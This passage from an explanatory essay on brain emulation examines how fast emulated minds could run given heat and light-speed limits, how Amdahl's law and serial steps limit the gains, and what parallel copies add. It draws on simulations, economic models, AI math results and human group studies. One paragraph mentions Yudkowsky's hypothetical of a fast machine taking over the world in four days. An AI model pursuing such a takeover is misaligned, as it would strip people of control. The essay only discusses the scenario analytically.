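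Making the machine smaller raises the limit, but also concentrates its heat. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Even an equally efficient computer would use 20 megawatts at a million times human speed. If it were also the size of a brain, its surface would have to shed nearly five times as much heat per square centimetre as the Sun's.

### Power and cooling

Present chips are much less energy-efficient than a brain. An H100 uses 700 watts, so the memo's 20,000 chips would use 14 megawatts, excluding cooling, or 700,000 times as much as a brain. If they ran the emulation at 5× speed, each subjective hour would take 140,000 times as much energy as an hour of ordinary thought. Erdil finds a much smaller gap, with one H100 matching the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP/s at 35 times the power. His figure is for a computer that does as much useful arithmetic as a brain, while most of the memo's chips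 store a copy of the brain's synapses.

At the memo's most favourable efficiency, an emulation running at human speed would use 2.8 megawatts, and its power use would rise in proportion to its speed. Running it at 10,000 times human speed would take 28 gigawatts, about as much as 28 large nuclear reactors produce. A million times human speed would take 2,800 gigawatts, which is most of the electricity the world now generates.

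A fast emulation therefore needs a large machine, simply to get rid of the heat, and a large machine has a lower light-speed limit. Suppose the emulation uses p watts in real time and its cooling system can remove q watts from each cubic metre. At s times human speed it must fill s × p/q cubic metres. If it is a cube, the limit for the fastest nerve signals becomes

s = 375,000 / (s × p/q)^(1/3)

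The densest liquid-cooled racks of AI chips now handle about 100 kilowatts per cubic metre. With that cooling and the memo's figure of 2.8 megawatts, the speed works out to about 6,600×, in a cube 57 metres across using 18 gigawatts. If the hardware were as efficient as a brain, the speed would be about 127,000×, in a cube three metres across using 2.5 megawatts. Allowing for the slower signals inside a brain would raise both speeds about sixfold.

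By this rough estimate, the speed of light and the need to remove heat would not rule out Bostrom's 10,000× speedup, but an emulation running that fast on present chips would need an impractical amount of power. Much more efficient hardware would bring the power down to a practical level. Running at a million times human speed would require far better cooling in addition to more efficient hardware.

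Hanson expects emulations to use reversible computers, which avoid much of the usual energy loss by not discarding information as they calculate. He thinks they would need much less energy than a human brain running at the same speed. But reversible circuits save the most energy when they switch slowly, so the saving shrinks as the emulation speeds up. He imagines cooling pipes filling about half the volume of an emulation city. He thinks the typical emulation would run at only about 1,000 times human speed.

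### What computers have run so far

No computer has yet run a human-sized brain model in real time. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) used 14,012 graphics processors to run a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. One simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired seven times a second on average, 78.8 seconds when they fired 15 times and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is the slowest of these results, and the model ran at about 1/65 when its firing rate was closer to the cortex's.

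This was still a great improvement on earlier work. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a model of a cat's visual cortex with 1.6 billion neurons on 147,456 processors. It ran 643 times slower than real time when its neurons averaged one spike per second, and the slowdown grew in proportion to the firing rate, to about 4,500 times at seven spikes per second. The model by Lu and colleagues had more than 50 times as many neurons and was about 70 times faster.

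The simulation was also much simpler than an emulation would be. Each neuron was a single point, spikes arrived without delay, and the connections never changed. Neurons received at most about 1,000 connections on average, although the number in a real brain can reach 10,000. Lu and colleagues used brain scans of a team member to set how densely different regions connected, but the scans could not show individual synapses. As in the memo, memory determined how many neurons each processor could hold.

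The model advanced in steps of one millisecond, each of which took at least 65 milliseconds to run. To run at 5×, the memo's emulation would have to complete a shorter step, with more detailed neurons, in 20 microseconds, which is more than 3,000 times faster. An H100 is much faster than the processors Lu and colleagues used, but by far less than 3,000 times, so most of the improvement would have to come from better programs and better links.

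Supercomputers can simulate detailed neurons in a smaller brain. Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues simulated a mouse's entire cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and presented the work as *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation* at a supercomputing conference in November 2025. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The mouse model still leaves out plasticity and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond.

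Fugaku achieved that speed with only about 60 neurons on each of its 145,728 nodes. Arkhipov thinks a macaque's brain, with six billion neurons, would also fit on the machine. Each node would hold about 600 times as many neurons. If the running time rose in proportion, one simulated second would take more than five hours, so a model that fits on a computer may still run too slowly to be useful.

Researchers are now using larger machines to attempt models at the scale of the human brain. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team at Jülich in Germany plans to run 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex has, on the supercomputer JUPITER. The LineShine model is already larger, but Feng and colleagues don't report how its speed compares with real time.

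Running the whole-brain model on 18,432 nodes instead of 4,608, four times as many, made it about 3.8 times as fast. This is a direct test of Hanson's rule that cost rises in proportion to speed, and the result is close to the rule, though it covers only a small part of the range he has in mind. A half-brain model did almost as well up to 9,216 nodes. Doubling the nodes again made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the processors had too little computation left to do while they communicated.

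LineShine's programmers also saved memory in a way that would not work for an emulation. Their model draws its synapses at random and never changes them, so the program can regenerate them from a short formula whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent of its original level. A real person's synapses follow no such formula and change as the person learns, so an emulation would have to store them.

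## What faster thinking gains and what holds it back

The time saved by running an emulation at 10,000× human speed depends on how much of the work is thinking and how many of its steps must wait for earlier ones, so some tasks speed up by less than 10,000 times.

### Chains of dependent steps

Software managers have a saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month. Yudkowsky quotes a version of it to explain why some projects need time more than they need people. To put this as a formula, let W be all the thinking a project requires, in thinker-years. Let D be its serial depth, expressed as the years one person would take over the longest chain of dependent steps. N minds running at speed factor s then need at least

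T = max(W / (N × s), D / s)

years. N appears only in the first term, so extra minds stop helping once that term has fallen to D/s, while extra speed reduces both terms.

For example, a project might need 1,000 thinker-years and have a serial depth of 20 years. Fifty people could finish it in 20 years if they never got in one another's way, and a thousand people could not finish it any sooner. One emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would need a year, and fifty copies at that speed would need about a week.

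D is hard to know for a real field of research, because some discoveries came in the order they did by accident. Yudkowsky inferred long chains from Intel's reluctance to double its research staff, but Shulman pointed out that the company might also have been waiting for other people's discoveries.

Within a single brain, chains of sequential steps are short. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second, such as recognising a friend, takes at most about a hundred steps in sequence, although billions of neurons may take part. Deeper thoughts take longer. Yudkowsky calculates that a nonstop human conversation, with one remark every five seconds, would reach about a trillion remarks after 150,000 years. A 2013 computer processor performed a hundred times as many steps in a day, though each was far simpler than a remark. An emulation talking to itself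 at 10,000 times human speed would complete a conversation of that length in 15 years.

### Amdahl's law

Most work includes something besides thinking. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If a share p of the work runs s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, a job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s. The gain is therefore

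total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking at 100× | Thinking at 10,000× | Thinking at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 90% | 9× | 10× | 10× |
| 99% | 50× | 99× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 91× | 909× | 999× |

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains the same idea with the example of a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, making it only 2.5 times as fast overall. Even with an infinitely fast car, the trip would still take an hour because of the shopping.

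The limit looks worse from the emulation's perspective. If a project takes a human nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, an emulation running 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about eight hours. The experiments would still take a year, which the emulation would experience as 10,000 years. Bostrom's emulation could write a thesis on number theory in an afternoon, but not one that required watching oak trees grow.

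Yudkowsky argues that thinking is the main constraint in most fields, because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were holding research back, scientists would work in shifts to keep them busy, as they do at particle accelerators and large telescopes. This is good evidence that people are the bottleneck now, but it doesn't show that they would still be one if they thought 10,000 times faster. If a laboratory spends even a tenth of its time waiting for experiments, faster thinking can speed up its work at most tenfold. A closed laboratory also isn't always idle, because cells keep growing in the incubator overnight.

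It is also hard to tell how much of their time people spend thinking. Yudkowsky guessed that about twenty days of consecutive thought, and perhaps much less, separated his views at seventeen from his views in 2013, sixteen years later. An emulation of him running at 10,000× could have done that much thinking in about three minutes. But a faster brain would have saved him almost no time if he needed those years to meet people and see what happened to computers.

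### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he criticized a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours, orders custom proteins by email and has working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly argued that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the body ages by reading all the existing research, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Similarly, he thought physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations would help, but somebody would have to check them against real cells, which grow at their own pace. He accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but not that its discoveries would be instant.

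In terms of Amdahl's law, Kelly thinks the share of work that speed can't touch is large. Yudkowsky's reply is that this share isn't fixed, because a fast thinker with thousands of years to spare would look for ways to reduce it. The supplement to his book with Soares lists several:

- The thinker might find that old observations already contain the answer.
- It might invent a quicker test, or run many unreliable ones at the same time.
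- It might combine several experiments into one and spend extra thought untangling the results.
- It might order a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering each drug separately.
- It might build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right, and skip the tests.

If such methods cut the ten-year project's experiments from a year to five weeks, the total speed-up would rise from 10× to about 103×. People already make trades between thinking and experimenting. Software engineers test constantly because testing takes little time or money. Designers of a space probe think for years before launch and fit as many experiments on board as they can.

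Some of the methods depend more on money than on thought. A biologist might want to know which of 1,000 doses of a drug is the highest a microbe can survive, when each test takes a week. If she tests one dose at a time and halves the range each week, she needs ten tests and ten weeks. If she pays for 999 tests at once, she has the answer in one week. As a compromise, she could run 31 tests in the first week and up to 31 in the second, and have the answer in two weeks. None of these plans requires much thinking, and a faster mind could beat the one-week plan only by inventing a quicker test.

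The best example of thought replacing experiment is general relativity. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, so there was good evidence for it before anyone made a new observation. The supplement says it took eight years to test the theory on new data, with no loss to science. Those eight years run from 1911, when Einstein predicted half the correct bending of starlight, to the eclipse of 1919. He corrected the figure in 1915 by completing the theory, without eclipse data.

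Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in *That Alien Message*, that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. A computational physicist argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that this is wrong, or at least misleading. Near the Earth's surface, relativity's corrections to Newton's gravity are smaller than one part in a billion, and an image a thousand pixels high cannot show the apple's position nearly that precisely. A clever enough mind might still think of the theory, which is all Yudkowsky claimed, but the frames would give it no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's.

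Large projects give Yudkowsky more support. The supplement cites the Human Genome Project. It finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, but researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. Improving the equipment took time too, and he concedes that new instruments are much slower to build than new software.

Protein folding, the problem in Kelly's scenario, has since become a partial test. In 2013 Yudkowsky set out the argument that if pure thought could predict protein structures, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020 the AI program AlphaFold predicted many structures accurately enough to save months of laboratory work on each. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, which fits Kelly's view that data come first. The nanotechnology Yudkowsky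 described has not followed, though no superintelligence has worked on it.

Yudkowsky accepts that a fast mind would have to wait, but thinks the wait might not seem long to anyone else. He imagines a machine that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins. That machine would have to run at nearly two million times human speed, far faster than a realistic computer could run an emulated brain.

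### The sealed room

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, considers what people would do if they had a sealed room from a cartoon, where a year passes for each day outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it.

The occupants can't leave or send a message until the year is over, and they have only what they brought. A researcher whose hard drive fails on the second day may be unable to work for the rest of the year. All the food must keep for a year, and there is no doctor unless one of the occupants is one. Even with good equipment, a researcher working alone can spend months on a mistake that a colleague would have noticed over lunch. A group might catch more of its members' mistakes, but its members might also agree on the wrong approach.

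The occupants also age by a year, so the room gives them no extra thinking time over a lifetime, but it lets them do some of their thinking sooner. That is valuable in a race, and Gwern expects hedge funds and software companies to pay millions for a year's head start. But Amdahl's law applies to them too. Google's programmers might emerge after a day with a year's worth of improvements to Android, which other people would still have to test, review and send to customers at the usual pace. Many computing jobs wouldn't need the room, because 365 cheap servers can do in a day what one server does in a year, but this doesn't work for jobs with long chains of steps that must run in order.

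An emulation escapes most of these drawbacks. It keeps its internet connection, and it can work on something else or slow down to real time while it waits for a reply. It draws on the outside world's power stations and factories instead of a year's supplies. It does not age, although it might not stay mentally sound for centuries. Gwern concludes that people who doubt the value of speed are wrongly picturing the room instead of a computer.

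The room is better than the emulation in one respect, however, because it speeds up everything inside it and not only the occupants' thoughts. Gwern notes that wine and cheese would mature there at 365 times the normal speed, and that biologists could watch primates grow old. A thirty-year study of ageing monkeys would take thirty days in the room. An emulation running at the same speed would have to wait the full thirty years, which it would experience as nearly 11,000. For research into ageing, which is Kelly's example, the room would therefore be far more valuable than the emulation.

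### What extra thinking time has bought so far

Amdahl's law assumes that accelerated thinking is as useful as ordinary thinking and happens sooner. But the value of each extra hour may fall as a thinker runs out of good ideas. Chess, examinations and AI models provide some evidence on this, though none of it involves a mind that has had centuries to think.

In 1996 the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon examined matches in which Garry Kasparov played teams of four to eight strong players simultaneously. He had to divide his time among the boards, while each opponent thought about only one. He performed about 100 rating points below his usual strength, a gap that normally gives the stronger player a score of about 64 per cent. Taking six boards as typical, thinking six times as long added 100 rating points. If every further sixfold increase added another 100, an emulation of Kasparov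 running at 10,000 times human speed would gain about 500. It would score about 95 per cent against the human Kasparov, but would probably still lose to the best chess programs.

Another psychologist, Bruce Burns, compared players' ordinary ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes per game. In 2004 he reported that blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in ratings, although the players had less than 5 per cent of the usual time. Most of the difference between strong and weak players therefore appears even when they have little time to calculate. This suggests that speed is a poor substitute for talent in chess, but it does not measure how much any one player gains from extra time, because everyone in a blitz tournament is short of time.

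Chess is an imperfect analogy for faster thinking because a game lasts only a few hours and the rules never change. An emulation with a century between moves could study the game and become a better player. But chess also leaves out one limit on faster thinking, since players never have to wait for an experiment.

A similar pattern appears in examinations. Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2004) gave some candidates about 50 per cent more time per question by removing questions from 30-minute sections of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800, and mathematics scores by less than 30. Stronger candidates tended to gain more, while those with scores of 400 or lower gained nothing, so lack of time was evidently not what limited them. Still, examiners choose questions that people can answer in a minute or two, so the study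 provides little evidence about problems that take years.

People benefit more from extra time when the work is open-ended. In 2024 the evaluation group METR gave machine-learning research tasks to 61 human experts and several AI agents. When each side had two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. The humans were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high with 32. AI agents have improved greatly since then, but the result still shows that humans can make good use of extra time. The 32-hour figure is less relevant to speed, because it came from taking the best of several separate attempts, which is more like running several copies than letting one think for longer.

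Researchers can vary an AI model's thinking time more easily than a person's. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues made a model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" when it was about to finish. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50 to 57 per cent. Later that year, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues found tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate, sometimes because irrelevant details increasingly distracted them.

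By late 2026, models were using a few hours of reasoning to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes giving a commercial model an open problem and waiting "an hour or two". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, about 63 per cent of which were full solutions. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt.

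Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took one to twenty million tokens. A person thinking aloud at 150 words a minute would need two weeks to ten months of full-time work to produce that much text. In this loose sense, the model worked at 30 to 550 times human speed.

An average of three hours does not show how many more problems the model would have solved in thirty hours. More than nine-tenths of the 4,000 problems remained without a published result, and some of those may have needed an idea that the model wouldn't have found with more time. One of the most important results, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours. The model is also a poor stand-in for a sped-up person, because it has learned from far more mathematics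 than anyone could read and its developers trained it to make good use of long reasoning. An emulation would start with one person's education and habits.

### Proofs and drug trials

Fast thinking ought to help most in mathematics, since a proof requires no laboratory. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) reports that 95 of the problems on djbinder's list of the top 300 were solved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI.

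The same article equates the previous six months' progress with 25 years of ordinary research, a speed-up of 50×. By Amdahl's law, speed alone could produce that gain only if steps that can't be accelerated made up no more than 2 per cent of the original work. But the estimate doesn't measure speed alone, because AI also contributed greater knowledge and many simultaneous attempts. It also counts a problem as finished once a proof exists, which leaves out the months or years people may need to understand the proof.

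Practical benefits take longer still. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's new results. He had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas. But turning an idea into a better battery or medicine usually requires more laboratory work.

Thinking can take up very little of the time needed to develop a medicine, as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows. Researchers settled on its design on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, eleven months later. A designer who thought 10,000 times as fast would have saved at most two days. That figure understates what fast minds could have done, because the design depended on years of earlier research, and better planning might have shortened the manufacturing and paperwork.

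The trials would have been harder to shorten. In the last of them, about 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the final analysis came only after 196 had caught the disease. With more volunteers, the trial would have reached that number sooner. But regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, and adding volunteers would not have made slow side effects develop any faster.

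The vaccine was unusually quick. Most new drugs spend years in trials, partly because the diseases themselves are slow. Testing whether a cancer drug helps patients survive for five years takes at least five years. Doctors sometimes use a faster test, as Yudkowsky advises, and measure whether a tumour shrinks instead. Before relying on that, they need evidence from other long trials that shrinkage predicts survival.

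While waiting for one drug trial to finish, a fast emulation could supervise thousands of others, giving each more attention than a human researcher could. Patients might get many more new drugs, but each drug would arrive only a little sooner. Thousands of ordinary researchers could achieve much the same, so in this kind of work thinking faster has little advantage over employing more researchers.

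## What many copies working in parallel gain

Ten thousand copies of a researcher could easily supervise 10,000 drug trials at once. If they worked together on a single problem, they would have to avoid duplicating work and all making the same mistakes.

### Work that divides well

A job divides well if people can do its parts separately and check each part without seeing the rest. Factoring a very large number is an example. Each volunteer can try a different range, and anyone can check a claimed factor with a single division, so the organisers can safely accept answers from strangers. The chapters of a novel are as easy to hand out, but nobody can judge a later chapter without having read the earlier ones.

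Work that requires a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, is hard to divide among copies. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use complexity theory to define a class of "inherently serial" problems, in which they include some mathematical reasoning and physical simulations.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total amount of computing. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. In a planning game where each move depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent.

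Checking also limited mistakes, which multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently but only about fourfold when a coordinator examined their work before combining it. Teams tended not to be worth the effort once a single agent could do more than 45 per cent of the tasks. But this was a harsh test of copying, because the team members had to share one agent's budget, whereas someone who copies an emulation normally buys more hardware for the copy.

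### Research effort as N^λ

Economists have a standard way of allowing for duplicated work, which comes from a 1995 model by Charles Jones. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of technology, so the left-hand side is its growth rate. E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people look for them at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is less than 1, progress less than doubles because some of them repeat each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

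N equally able copies therefore count as N^λ researchers:

| λ | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 1,600 | 63,000 |

N copies running at s times human speed do the work of s × N^λ researchers, at least while the work is all thinking. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of copies less than doubles the output, because copies duplicate some of each other's work. Doubling the speed of one mind avoids this loss. With λ at 0.5 and enough hardware for 10,000 years of human-speed thinking per year, an owner could get the work of 100 researchers from 10,000 copies at human speed, 1,000 from 100 copies at 100×, or 10,000 from one emulation at 10,000×.

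Published estimates of λ are rather low. Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined them in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found an average of about 0.2, at which 10,000 copies would do the work of six people. They also found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour, which is what copying adds, and lower in samples that included only rich countries.

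λ could be higher or lower for emulations than for human researchers. A human field that expands quickly has to hire and train less able people, which makes adding researchers look less useful than it would be if they were all equally good. Copies would all be as good as the original, but they would bring a narrower range of ideas than new people do. No country has ever multiplied its researchers 10,000-fold in a year, so economists are extrapolating from much smaller changes. The value of 10,000 copies is about 250 times greater if λ is 0.8 than if it is 0.2.

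### A ceiling on useful division

Taken literally, the N^λ model allows any discovery to arrive in ten minutes if enough people work on it. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell imagines a team of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However large the team, it could not do this in ten minutes, because somebody has to think of an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

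Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let people divide research, coordinate it and put the results together. The amount of research that counts is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways of using them. If P is the largest number of researchers that present methods can keep usefully busy, a simple version is

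progress ∝ (the smaller of N and P)^λ

If returns diminish steadily, each new researcher adds less than the one before but always adds something, whereas if there is a ceiling on how many researchers a field can use, those beyond it add nothing. Suppose a field grows overnight from 1,000 researchers to 10 million, and λ is 0.5. Without a ceiling, progress becomes 100 times as fast. With a ceiling of 50,000, it becomes only about seven times as fast. If better methods doubled the ceiling every year, the field could use all 10 million after about seven and a half years.

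History provides little evidence about where the ceiling is. Trammell thinks that methods have usually improved quickly enough to keep up with the number of researchers, so the shortage has been of people. A ceiling that never mattered before would not show up in the data, so past growth is a poor guide to what would happen if millions of emulations suddenly arrived.

The ceiling also matters to the argument about a runaway project, in which better technology yields more researchers, who improve the technology again. Trammell applies the model to AI systems that do AI research. If methods of dividing work improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling makes no difference. If they improve more slowly than the supply of effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later and more gradually. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary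 exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising. The equation Shulman used for an emulation project counts every extra researcher in full, so either a ceiling or a low λ would slow the explosion he describes.

Being copies might considerably raise the limit on what emulations can gain by working in parallel. Trammell expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share their records without years of training. But he describes this as a one-time jump, after which progress would again depend on finding better ways to divide the work.

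Shared equipment can impose a limit of its own. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula for AI research in which researchers can only partly make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. If the two inputs have equal weight, the formula is

pace = (½ × C^(−0.2) + ½ × N^(−0.2))^(−5)

where C and N are computing power and researchers as multiples of today's. With C fixed at 1, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress 15 times as fast, and a million times as many make it 24 times as fast. An unlimited number would make it about 30 times as fast. The result depends heavily on the exponent, for which there is little direct evidence. Changing it from −0.2 to −0.5 lowers the limit to four times today's pace, while changing it to −0.1 raises the limit to about a thousand.

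### Mistakes that copies share

Suppose 100 astronomers each estimate the distance to a star, with a typical error of σ. If their errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the average will have a typical error of σ/10. But if they all rely on the same faulty calibration, it will shift all their estimates in the same direction, and averaging will not remove that error.

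The correlation between any two astronomers' errors, ρ, measures how far they go wrong together. The variance of the average of N estimates, which is the square of its typical error, is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not, so the typical error never falls below σ√ρ. At ρ = 0.5 that is 0.71σ, which means that no number of copies can reduce the error by more than about 29 per cent. The following table gives the error of the average as a percentage of one mind's error:

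| Correlation ρ | 10 minds | 100 minds | Unlimited minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If the errors of any two minds have a correlation of ρ, an unlimited number of those minds is as good as 1/ρ independent ones. A million copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore about as good as two people whose errors are unrelated, and slightly worse than three strangers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1.

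Nobody knows what ρ, the correlation between errors, would be for copies of a person. Two copies that started from the same file, received the same question and ran without random noise would give the same answer, so the second would add nothing. Different experiences would make their errors less alike, but they would still share an education and much of their temperament. Trammell makes this point about AI models, whose biases are highly correlated across instances. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

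Copying a more accurate person can make up for a good deal of correlation between the copies' errors. If the copied astronomer's typical error is half that of her colleagues, unlimited copies of her with a correlation of 0.5 do as well as 36 colleagues with a correlation of 0.1, though a larger group of colleagues would do better.

Shared errors also do less harm when somebody can check the answer. If 10,000 copies look for a counterexample to a conjecture and one finds it, the failures of the other 9,999 don't matter. But the copies might all think the right approach is silly, so that none tries it. A manager could reduce this risk by telling half the copies to assume that the conjecture is false, whatever they believe.

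### Copying a trained worker

One advantage copies have over a group of strangers is that only one of them has to be trained in a skill before the rest are made. Suppose a company needs 10,000 specialists, 100 in each of 100 fields, and each field takes five years to learn. Human recruits would need a total of 50,000 years of study. With emulations, the company could train one in each field, for a total of 500 subjective years, and then make 100 copies of each graduate. If the students all studied at the same time and ran at 100× human speed, they would finish in about 18 days.

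Specialising after copying would also make the copies' errors less alike. An emulation that has spent five years on statistics and a copy that has spent them on chemistry would each notice mistakes the other misses. They would still share some biases, because both would keep the original's ideas about what makes a question interesting.

Newly made copies would need very little explanation from one another. They would understand the original's shorthand, know which of her old papers contained an error and remember why she gave up on an idea ten years ago. Hanson and Shulman both expect that copies would also have more reason than most colleagues to trust each other. Scientists put a lot of effort into protecting their ideas from rivals and arguing over credit, and copies might do less of both. Trammell adds that AI researchers will presumably not be tempted to leave a laboratory and start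 a competitor. That is less certain for emulations, since the best person to copy might well be someone with a history of founding companies.

These advantages shrink as the copies diverge. After five years in different fields, two copies would be more like old friends than the same person, and would have to explain things to each other. Divergence also makes copies better at catching one another's mistakes, so an owner has to trade some ease of coordination for better error checking.

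Even with perfect trust, the copies in a large group could not all keep in touch with one another. Ten workers form 45 pairs, while 10,000 form nearly 50 million. If keeping in touch with one colleague takes 1 per cent of a worker's time, keeping in touch with everyone in a group of 101 would take all of it. Large organisations avoid this with managers and written records, and an organisation of copies would need them too.

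### Evidence from human groups

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and they had a day to choose each of their moves by majority vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had put more effort into the game than into any other in his career.

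Voting alone probably would not have troubled Kasparov. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had beaten an online crowd in 32 moves, though in a much faster game. Kasparov's opponents had time to discuss their moves on a public forum, which he later admitted to reading. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old American champion and one of their four official advisers, collected the best analysis and turned it into recommendations, which the voters followed for most of the game. The crowd evidently played far better than its average member, but much of the credit belongs to the few people who sorted its ideas. The game also shows that numbers alone help little against a better player.

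Mathematicians tried something similar in 2009, when Timothy Gowers started the Polymath project by inviting readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments and solved the main problem. But 27 people is a small team by the standards of an emulation economy, and a handful of them did most of the work.

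A later Polymath project shows more clearly what a group adds to an individual. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number before. Tao organised a Polymath project that lowered the figure to 4,680 within a few months. James Maynard, also working alone, then lowered it to 600 with a different method, which Tao found independently. A second round of the project combined the new method with the old techniques and reached 246. The group was excellent at improving an argument whose parts different people could work on and check, but the two largest conceptual advances came from individuals.

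The division was less clear in Polymath's attempt on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about patterns in sequences of +1 and −1. The project stalled without a proof in 2010. Tao solved the problem himself in 2015, using a simplification the group had found and a suggestion from a reader of his blog. These cases were not controlled experiments, and Polymath's volunteers chose problems they thought a group could help with.

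Psychologists have run controlled experiments, but on much smaller problems. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, a series of tasks such as solving puzzles and making joint decisions. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation. It correlated only weakly with the members' average or highest individual intelligence, and more strongly with how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

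Other researchers doubted this. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the published data and questioned whether they supported a single general factor of group intelligence. That year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies of 312 people in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Woolley and her collaborators replied in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and concluded that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skill.

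The disagreement affects whom to copy. If Bates and Gupta are right, a group of copies will be about as clever as the original, so the builders should choose the cleverest person they can find. If Woolley is right, they should care more about whether the person listens to others. None of the studies included groups of identical people or groups of more than a few members, so they provide no direct evidence about a thousand copies of one person.

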